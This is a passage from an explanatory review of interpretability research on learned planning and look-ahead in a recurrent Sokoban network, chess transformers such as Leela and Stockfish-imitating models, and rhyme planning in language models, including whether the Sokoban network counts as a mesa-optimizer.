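*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with gates that control what it keeps from one step to the next. A ConvLSTM arranges these units in a grid, which here matches the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The layer updates each square's numbers from the three-by-three patch around it, using the same small sets of weights, called kernels, everywhere on the board.

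Most researchers study DRC(3,3), which has three of these layers and runs all three three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence. Each run through the layers is called a tick. The last layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick, and activations carry over from one move to the next. A small network at the end converts the activations into a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of future reward.

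Solving a level earns a reward of 10. Each box pushed onto a target adds 1, each box pushed off one subtracts 1, and every step carries a small penalty. Guez and colleagues set that penalty at 0.01, and later researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, set it at 0.1. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the easiest of three grades. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and a network with forward simulation built into its design solved 84%. DRC(3,3) had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

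Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more thinking time. They also asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planning process almost perfectly. Such a network could be fully amortized by this report's definitions, so their tests were not meant to distinguish stored answers from internal search.

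The researchers tested whether extra computation time helped the network by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised its success on medium levels by about 5%, while a recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve. A larger DRC solved 80% of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes, while a programmed tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% but took ten hours.

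### What the extra time is for

A FAR.AI post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, announced a replication of DRC(3,3) and called the network a mesa-optimizer. One reader asked whether the network used the extra steps to plan or only to extract more complicated features from the board, as a deeper network without recurrence would.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested how giving the network more time to compute affected its play. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, but going beyond 16 steps lowered it slightly. On levels that it could solve only with the extra time, the network without that time pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra steps mostly helped it avoid an early push that made the level unsolvable.

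The network also sometimes gains extra time to compute by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these cycles begin in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the network to stand still for six steps removed about 75% of the early ones. The researchers then retrained the network with an option to stand still that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more often the network stood still, while the total number of steps it spent in cycles stayed about the same. An accidental habit of walking in circles would not explain this substitution. Training seems to have favoured delay because it lets the network compute for longer.

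These results make it likely that the extra computation improves later moves, but they don't show what the network is computing. Researchers had to look at its activations to find out.

### Three conditions for planning

Bush and colleagues define planning without requiring an explicit world model. In their account an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
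2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

To look for plans, Bush and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. If g is the list of 32 activations that one layer holds for a square, the probe computes a score for each label k,

score(k) = w_k · g

and picks the label with the highest score. The researchers learn the weights w_k from examples and leave the network itself unchanged. One probe predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off the square, with "never" as a fifth label. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it.

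To check whether the probes were solving part of the puzzle themselves, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. It did far worse than the probes trained on the network's activations. Adding activations from the surrounding squares hardly improved these activation probes, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square at that square. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets.

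The arrows also show plans growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, often in several places at once. In some levels the arrows first follow an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then shift to a longer one. When the researchers held the network still for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks, so the network evidently uses some of the extra time to improve its plan.

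A network can contain information that it never uses, so an accurate probe can't establish the third condition. A causal intervention can, because it changes the activations and tests whether behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues added a probe's own weights to the activations of chosen squares:

g ← g + w_k

They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 more with the same choice for a box. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. Intervening on the last layer made the network solve the level by the long route 98.8% of the time for the player and 80.6% for the box. Random weights of a similar size did so 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

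The evidence that the network forms plans that influence its behaviour is therefore strong, at least on these hand-made levels, but the evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker. It consists of selected examples in which a better plan replaced a bad one, and a process that repairs a single plan step by step could produce the same pictures without comparing alternatives.

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues tested directly whether the network searches, which they defined as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They could not find a probe that recovered the value of each plan, and the extra time the network needed on a level didn't track the number of positions that A* search examines on it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

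Their evidence for a plan was much firmer. On hard standard levels, their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. Interventions based on the probe produced the intended move in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and ignored any that would obviously trap a box.

### Plans in single channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the plan could be seen without probes. They inspected all 96 of the network's channels (32 in each layer) by hand and identified 59 "path channels" that store future movements. In a box-right channel, for example, a high value on a square means the player will push a box on that square to the right. In the small level above, an ideal box-right channel would be active on the box's square and on the free square next to it.

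To check the labels, the researchers took 10,000 moves and tried to make the network choose a different move by editing channels. The scores in the table are the percentages of attempts that worked.

| Channels | Number | What they store | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction of a future push from each square | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the player will leave each square | 53.2% |
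| Combined path | 29 | Future movements in two or more directions | Not given |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly the locations of targets | Not given |
| No label | 21 | Unclear | Not given |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning, because the next-action channels sit just before the output and any network needs something like them. The score for box movement is more informative. Agent-movement channels score lower partly because they affect the choice only when the player isn't pushing a box. The earlier probes scored 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect the move.

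The researchers also used ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what it contributes. They disabled only a channel's memory, by setting its previous value to zero and letting the network recompute it from the current board. This kept the activations closer to their normal values. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the gap, since ablating a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The network therefore relies heavily on paths it computed before earlier moves.

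Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network store two plans for one square. If one box has to move right across a square and another has to move down across it later, a long-term channel holds the downward push until the first box has passed. The downward push then moves into a short-term channel.

### How the network builds a path

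The first kernels read the board and raise the activation of path channels next to boxes, targets and the player. This creates short path fragments, which extension kernels then lengthen by about one square per layer. In the small level, activation in the box-right channel would start at the box and spread one square to the right. Another fragment would start just left of the target and spread back towards the box until the two joined.

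Separate kernels handle turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a path normally continues straight until something blocks it. Negative values at walls and other boundaries stop paths from extending into squares that a box can't enter.

The kernels encode where a push leads, and the negative values mark impossible pushes, so the network has learned part of a world model without being trained to predict the next board. Earning reward required some information about how boxes move, and training built that information into the weights.

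The kernels that lengthen a path can also remove one. On a 20-by-20 level, a path growing back from the target went up, turned right at a wall and then hit another wall. Negative values from the second wall spread back along the path and weakened it. Another direction then became stronger at an earlier junction, and a new path grew from there and joined the one coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values near the second wall to be positive, the network kept a path that went straight through the wall.

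They repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a planned square had suddenly faded next to a square with a negative value. Making the negative value positive kept the planned square active in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative values in short-term channels have other functions too, so the lower figure doesn't count strongly against the explanation. It does mean pruning accounts for only some of the changes in those channels.

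The last step chooses between competing directions. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so a small initial lead grows until only one direction remains active. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. They tested it on a level where a box could go right then down, or down then right, and both routes worked equally well. Both were visible at first, but one soon disappeared. When they removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

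The network then turns a box's route into moves for the player. Other kernels copy each push into an agent-movement channel, shifted by one square because the player stands behind the box. The agent-movement channels also extend a path from the player to that square. The next-action channels then pick out the player's first move.

For this architecture and this game, at least, training produces this mechanism early and repeatedly, even though its several parts depend on one another. The winner-takes-all pattern had formed after 19 million of the two billion training steps (less than 1%). Four more networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same winner-takes-all pattern.

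### Longer paths on larger boards

If this account is right, it should predict where the network fails. DRC(3,3) trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls. Its layers can process a board of any size, but its final part can't, so the researchers replaced that part with a small probe that predicts the next move. The modified network solved the 20-by-20 level just described but failed on 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 versions. It also failed on zigzag corridors larger than 15 by 15, no matter how much extra time it had.

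The path channels showed why. Activation faded as a path grew, and on the 40-by-40 board it didn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. More ticks can't help if the signal dies out on the way. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the kernels that maintain and extend the paths by a constant, without any further training. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved the 40-by-40 level, and it solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. A factor of 1.4 trapped it in a loop on the 40-by-40 board, where it could no longer abandon a bad path. (The main text of their paper gives 1.4 as the successful factor, but the appendix that describes the experiments gives 1.2.)

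The repair is good evidence for the account because the researchers used the mechanism to work out what to change. It also distinguishes two possible limits on such a network, the number of steps it may run and how well its activations survive those steps.

### Similar signs in newer networks

Bush and colleagues had already reported evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence and a DRC that played a version of Pac-Man. Two studies from September 2026 probe newer designs. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained DRC-inspired networks that pass through their layers only once per move. Networks that carried activations from move to move needed only two to four layers to reach their best performance, while those that started afresh each move benefited from more layers but still did worse.

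They then applied the probes of Bush and colleagues to two of the networks with memory. The four-layer network had a more complete plan at the start of a level, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves, and the two networks played almost equally well. This fits the ablation result, since both suggest that the network builds its plan over several moves.

*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) studied a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly before each move and keeps no memory between moves. The researchers used probes to predict the pushes in an optimal solution from 16 combinations of box and direction. Accuracy for the next push rose from 0.50 after one pass through the block to 0.75 after 16. For the fourth push it rose from 0.30 to 0.45, but for the sixteenth only from 0.27 to 0.30. Random guessing would score 0.0625, and a probe on the unprocessed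 board scored 0.16 for the sixteenth push. The network seems to represent the distant part of the solution roughly and use most of its repeated passes to work out the near part.

This is weaker evidence of planning than the work on DRC(3,3). Rusch and colleagues compared the activations with a solver's answers rather than with the network's later moves, and they didn't change the activations to test whether its moves would change accordingly.

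### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues claimed that DRC(3,3) settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. To meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the network must have both an internal search and an internal objective.

For the objective, the paper points to the activations in the path channels, which resemble a value function in some respects. Targets produce positive values and obstacles produce negative ones, and both spread along paths. When two directions conflict, the stronger one prevails.

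The activations differ from the training reward because they don't include a penalty for each step. The reward falls by 0.1 with every step, so a route with six extra pushes should earn at least 0.6 less, but path activations don't weaken in proportion to length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box and target first.

The researchers tested the effects of length and speed separately by editing the network's activations at the start of a level. They inserted two partial routes, with full lengths of 13 and 7, and left each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The choice depended on which route was closer to completion.

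This could be a different objective or only a property of how the search runs. The breadth-first program in the first section also favours short routes without storing a score for length. Taufeeque and colleagues call the mismatch benign, and on ordinary levels it rarely changes the choice of route. They also suspect that the network estimates its future reward by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the network has information about length but doesn't use it to choose between routes.

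The network meets the three parts of the definition of internal search to different degrees. It clearly generates candidates, since two complete routes can be active at once. It also keeps one route and suppresses the other, which goes beyond filling dead ends.

It is less clear whether the network evaluates plans. It marks blocked routes as bad, and a route's strength affects whether it survives, but the researchers have found no score for a whole plan, which the 2024 probe was meant to find. The choice of plan emerges from many local interactions, some of them unrelated to quality. For example, when two routes are equally good, unequal kernel weights favour down over right. Moving the player by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

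An earlier FAR.AI post, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, describes a simpler case, a network that spreads positive values from the two ends of a route and negative values from dead ends. The post's author called the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but thought its range of goals too narrow to reveal much about more capable mesa-optimizers. DRC(3,3) has a wider range, since its routes must follow the rules of pushing, but its goals are still limited to boxes and targets. The preference for targets is built into the kernels, and nobody has isolated a separate representation of the goal that could be swapped for another.

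The evidence supports, at most, the claim that DRC(3,3) searches for routes for individual boxes. Much of Sokoban's difficulty lies in deciding which box to move first and which target to leave free for another. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it decides when to switch, so it is unknown whether the network compares plans for the whole level or only routes within it.

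## Chess networks that play without external search

Unlike the Sokoban network, the strongest chess networks learn from programs that search. Studying them can therefore show whether imitating a planner leads a network to do any planning itself.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to store the conclusions on a very large scale. They took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and ran Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, on every legal move in every position. Stockfish searches through possible continuations and estimates the player's chance of winning. It produced 15.3 billion estimates at 50 milliseconds each:

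15.3 × 10⁹ × 0.05 seconds = 7.65 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 8,850 days

That is about 24 years of work if Stockfish does one estimate at a time. (The paper gives 8,864 days; the difference comes from rounding.) In the earlier formula, this time is part of T, the computation needed to prepare the network. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to choose a move this way. Even a network that ran instantly would have to choose about 510 million moves to save as much time as the labels took.

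Ruoss and colleagues then trained a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million weights to predict the estimates. Given a position and one legal move, it predicts the chance of winning after that move. A program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction. The program never tries out the opponent's replies, so any deeper look-ahead has to happen inside the network.

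The transformer solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles. Only 1.3% of the test puzzles began from a position in the training set, so memorized positions can't explain how well it plays.

### Ratings with and without search

The transformer reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, but Stockfish chose some of the moves. The labels gave every forced win a value of 100%, however many moves it took, so the network could keep switching between winning plans without finishing the game. When the network's predictions for its five best moves were all above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's choice among them.

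Online blitz is also a lenient test of playing strength. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because nobody has tested these networks in slow games and online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings.

The transformer's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues used that figure to set the scale for a tournament between programs, with these results:

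| Program | Network's first choice | One evaluation per legal move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-weight transformer | – | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | – | – | 2711 |

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Both programs had 400 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search per move in the last column. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points below an opponent should score on average

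1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. The transformer is 412 points below the engine it imitated, so it should score about 8.5% against it. Leela's network playing its first choice should score only about 4% against the same network with search.

Searchless play has improved since 2024, though by much less than search adds. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 191 million weights on games that Leela had played with search. On a scale that keeps the 2024 transformer at 2299, the new network scores 2374 when it plays its first choice and 2466 when it evaluates every legal move. The latter is the strongest searchless result of 2026 on that scale. Miłosz and colleagues trained this network further through self-play without search, which improved its first-choice play by about 17 points.

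Ratings on other scales can differ considerably. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the 270-million-weight transformer at 2505, based on games against Stockfish, and a version half its size at 2584. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 rating list with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444, both with search. Comparisons within one system are more reliable. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rating of 1658 for a network alone and 3251 for the same network with 100,000 rounds of search per move, although the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

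### Longer mates and unfamiliar boards

Miłosz and colleagues also tested how the Chessformer network's accuracy depends on the length of a forced checkmate. Before they trained it further, the network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. Part of the decline occurs because a mate in five requires five correct moves in a row, but a program that searched every line to the end would show no decline.

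Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar transformer to predict Stockfish's best move directly and found that it did worse on unfamiliar boards. On starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, 96.5% of its moves were legal but only 22.7% matched Stockfish's top move, compared with 56.3% on ordinary positions. The drop is partly due to the many reasonable moves available at the start of a game, since 88.8% of the transformer's moves were among Stockfish's top ten. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal and 2.0% matched Stockfish's top move.

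The network had evidently learned rules of movement that carry over to strange boards, but its judgement of which moves are good carried over much less well. This is what we would expect from an amortized policy, but it doesn't rule out some look-ahead inside the network. Look-ahead also requires judging the positions it reaches, and that judgement could fail on strange boards too.

The effect of depth is another indirect clue to whether these networks search internally. Ruoss and colleagues trained small transformers with different numbers of layers but about the same number of weights. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. If the networks carried out one step of a search per layer, accuracy might have kept rising beyond 16 layers. However, the deeper networks were also narrower, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence against search.

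### A later move inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested directly for look-ahead in a version of Leela's policy network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. As in AlphaZero, the network was trained to predict the share of visits each move received in a tree search. Jenner and colleagues examined the structure of this network, T82, and found that it is a transformer, although Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can study the information it holds at a particular square.

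In one of the researchers' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researchers reasoned that if the network looks ahead, it should hold information at h4 about the third move, the checkmate, and use it to choose the first move.

The researchers wanted positions that required more than rules of thumb to solve. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, then kept only those that the stronger network solved. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. The results therefore apply to difficult tactical positions in which the network succeeds, and provide little evidence about how it chooses most of its moves.

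Their main method was activation patching, which tests whether the activations in one part of a network matter to its output:

1. Run the network on the original position.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" position with a small change, such as an added or missing piece, that makes a different move best. Jenner and colleagues chose changes that had a large effect on Leela but little effect on the weaker network.
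3. Run it on the original position again, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted run.
4. Measure how far this lowers the log-odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability.

Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first and third moves' targets and the changed square, the most influential square in each position had an average effect of 0.55. In the example, information at h4 mattered most in the middle layers and information at g6 in the late ones.

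Head 12 of layer 12 seems to carry some information from the third move's target square back to the first move's target square. Each attention head has a 64-by-64 table of weights that sets how much every square receives from every other, and in this head the entry for that transfer is often large. Setting it to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The network has about 1.5 million such entries, and zeroing this one had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 together. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so the network must have other ways to find the move.

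The researchers also found heads that link squares a knight, bishop or rook move apart. These heads could compute what a piece would attack after the third move. When the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's target square, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer solutions.

Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target square. For each square y, it computes a score

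score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t)

where h_y holds the network's activations at y, h_t those at the first move's target square, and U and V are learned matrices. The square with the highest score was correct 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The high figure depends on the filtering, because every puzzle had a single best line that the network had solved.

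Together these experiments are good evidence of look-ahead, since the network represents a future move and uses that representation to choose the present one.

### Longer lines and rival lines

Jenner and colleagues studied only the correct line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended their methods to longer lines and to pairs of competing lines.

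Probes also found some information about the fifth and seventh moves, but they were less accurate for moves further ahead, and those for the seventh move did only somewhat better than probes on a random network. The mechanism also depended on the type of position. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, as in the knight example, and especially when the line ended in checkmate. When all three moves went to different squares, patching any single head had little effect.

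Cruz studied competing lines in 609 positions where the network gave each of two moves a probability of about one half. Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz concludes that the network considers several sequences of moves. But probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that makes one line's first move less likely will make the other's more likely, even if the network never compares the two lines. Cruz also says that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

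Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied competing moves in more detail, using the same network that Miłosz and colleagues trained further. They broke its computation into features, which are activation patterns that often have a recognizable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". For each of the network's two top moves, they found the 100 features that most influenced that move's probability. The two sets shared about 7% of their combined features on average, and only 1.6% when the network strongly favoured one move.

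The two sets also had little effect on each other. In positions where the network was confident, removing a feature changed later features in the same set by 67.1% on average, but those in the other set by only 1.8%. The network seems to work out its candidate moves largely in parallel. It compares them at the end, when the output layer turns their scores into probabilities, as any policy network does whether or not it looks ahead.

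Looking ahead along one line therefore does not amount to searching over many. The chess studies show that a network can contain information about more than one line, but they do not identify a mechanism for choosing between lines, such as the one in the Sokoban network that lets routes suppress each other.

### Solutions found and then dropped

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed that the network Jenner and colleagues had studied may not play the right move even when its look-ahead finds it.

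They used the logit lens, a method that shows what a network would output if it stopped early. Each layer of a transformer adds something to the activations it receives, and the output layer normally reads the result after the last layer. The logit lens applies the output layer to the activations after an earlier one, as if the later layers added nothing. Leela also rescales its activations in every layer, so Sandmann and colleagues kept the later rescaling steps, N, and removed everything else:

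policy after layer ℓ = softmax( output layer( N(h_ℓ) ) )

Here h_ℓ stands for the activations after layer ℓ, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The researchers then had these early policies play against each other.

| Policy read after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14, the full network | 2268 |

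The ratings rise quickly at first, level off in the middle layers and then rise steeply. Until the last few layers, the policy's ranking of the moves has almost no relation to the final ranking. Later layers often replace the moves that earlier layers favoured, so the network doesn't gradually become more certain of one move.

Later layers sometimes replace a correct move with a wrong one. Using the filters of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles that the network solved at some intermediate layer but failed at the end. An intermediate layer could find the right first move by luck, so they also required the full network to give each later move in the solution a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played. They call these positions forgotten puzzles.

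The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network instead plays a quiet move, without a capture or a check. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move the network chooses.

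One possible explanation is that look-ahead fails in these positions. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three experiments and found similar patterns. The third move's target square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. The single attention entry in head 12 of layer 12 mattered more than the head's other 4,095 entries in 61.6% of forgotten puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

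Look-ahead may not produce every intermediate solution. The researchers selected forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. Removing the attention entry took that move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, other heads or simple rules of thumb were enough to keep it there.

To find out what displaces the solutions, the researchers measured how much each layer's policy favours safe play. They used Stockfish 8's formulas for concepts such as king safety and the opponent's threats. If c(s) is the value of a concept in position s and π_ℓ(m) is the probability of move m after layer ℓ, the policy's preference for that concept is

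Σₘ π_ℓ(m) · [ c(position after m) − c(s) ]

The early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while the late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

Sandmann and colleagues then used steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations to change what the network does. They calculated the direction g that would most increase the final policy's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and moved the activations after layer 13 the opposite way:

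h ← h − 0.5 · H · g / ‖g‖

where H is the typical size of the activations. They had calculated g from ordinary positions and chosen the strength on a separate set of puzzles. The network now solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the separate set of 10,000, it solved 519 more puzzles than before but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

These results support the claim that a learned preference for safe moves displaces many of the solutions. However, with steering, the network also solved 34.4% of a separate set of puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. Most puzzle solutions are aggressive, so steering towards aggression will produce some of them without restoring anything the network had computed. Random directions helped much less, so the effect does depend on which direction is used.

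The preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games, since the last layer raises the network's rating by about 600 points even though it displaces many correct solutions. Miłosz and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained the Chessformer network on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 260 points.

Look-ahead can thus find the right move without determining which move the network plays. A researcher who found the mechanism and assumed that it controlled the network's moves would predict the wrong move in thousands of these puzzles. A wrong move also doesn't show that the network failed to find the right one. The newer network has similar failures. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can give checkmate in one move, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%.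 Removing a white pawn that plays no part in the checkmate raises the mating move's probability to 91.7%.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. Had these positions been in the training data, training would have pushed the network towards the solution, so the training target does not explain why the network got them wrong. The network had learned from a search and contained some look-ahead of its own, but it also had a preference that suits most positions and displaced the correct move in these.

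With enough external search, the full engine finds the solutions that appear in the network's earlier layers but are lost by its final output. It needs more search than it would if its policy came from layer 13, because the last layer steers the search away from the winning move. On puzzles that the network already solves, however, the last layer makes the engine's search more efficient.

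## Language models: planning within one pass and across many

The chess networks choose a move in one forward pass, whereas a language model runs a new pass for every token. It can therefore plan within a pass, by preparing for later words in its activations, or across passes, by writing out partial plans and reading them back. Readers can see only the written plans, which may not show how the model reached its answer.

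### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. A model could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or pick a rhyme first and write towards it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's computation with features that are easier to interpret. They then traced which features led to "rabbit". Important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

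When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end on "habit" and changed the words before it too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, steering towards "green" had an effect only at the line break.

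This is look-ahead, because the model represents a later word and uses it to choose earlier ones. It is weaker evidence of internal search, because although two candidate words were active at once, nobody showed that the model compares the lines they would lead to. The sound and the topic could be enough to favour one of them. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features.

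### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using a simpler method. They collected first lines for ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and averaged the activations at the end of the lines in each family. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they computed

v = 1.5 · (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

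and added v to the activations at a single token. When they did this at the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

They also tested whether the rest of the second line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word, then had the model complete what was left. For example, "light" is a likely completion of a fragment that ends "bathed in a golden", even without a line to rhyme with. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and when completing steered lines, the models produced the new rhyme at a similar rate. The researchers found a comparable effect with questions. When they steered a model towards an answer that starts with a consonant, it wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the answer.

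Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and starts in models with a billion weights, but that depends on what counts as a plan. Any model that rhymes has to use the sound of the first line's last word, and changing the activations there is much like changing the word itself. The effect on words before the rhyme does show preparation. But a model could prepare by favouring phrases that often come before "-ight" words, without choosing a particular word.

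The line break is a stricter test because it has no sound of its own. Steering there had a strong effect only in two Google models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar split by comparing what models store with what they use. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In the largest models of all three families they tested (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3), these activations held clear information about the word. They then replaced them with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this switched the second line to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, although the estimate comes from five pairs of prompts and plausibly ranges from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect, and these models kept relying on the rhyme word itself.

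In Gemma 3 27B, the influence moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Replacing the output of a single attention head at the line break had no measurable effect, so a search that tested heads only one at a time would have missed the mechanism. Replacing three heads together had almost no effect, but five heads together reproduced about 90% of the full effect when Ma and Rui isolated the path from the rhyme word through those heads.

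A study that relied on probes alone would have credited all three models with a plan at the line break.

### How far and how widely models plan

Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily as the predicted word got further away, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than word frequencies alone. In the couplets, the rhyming word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes predicted it far better. Models therefore seem to represent distant words mostly when the task requires it, although a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

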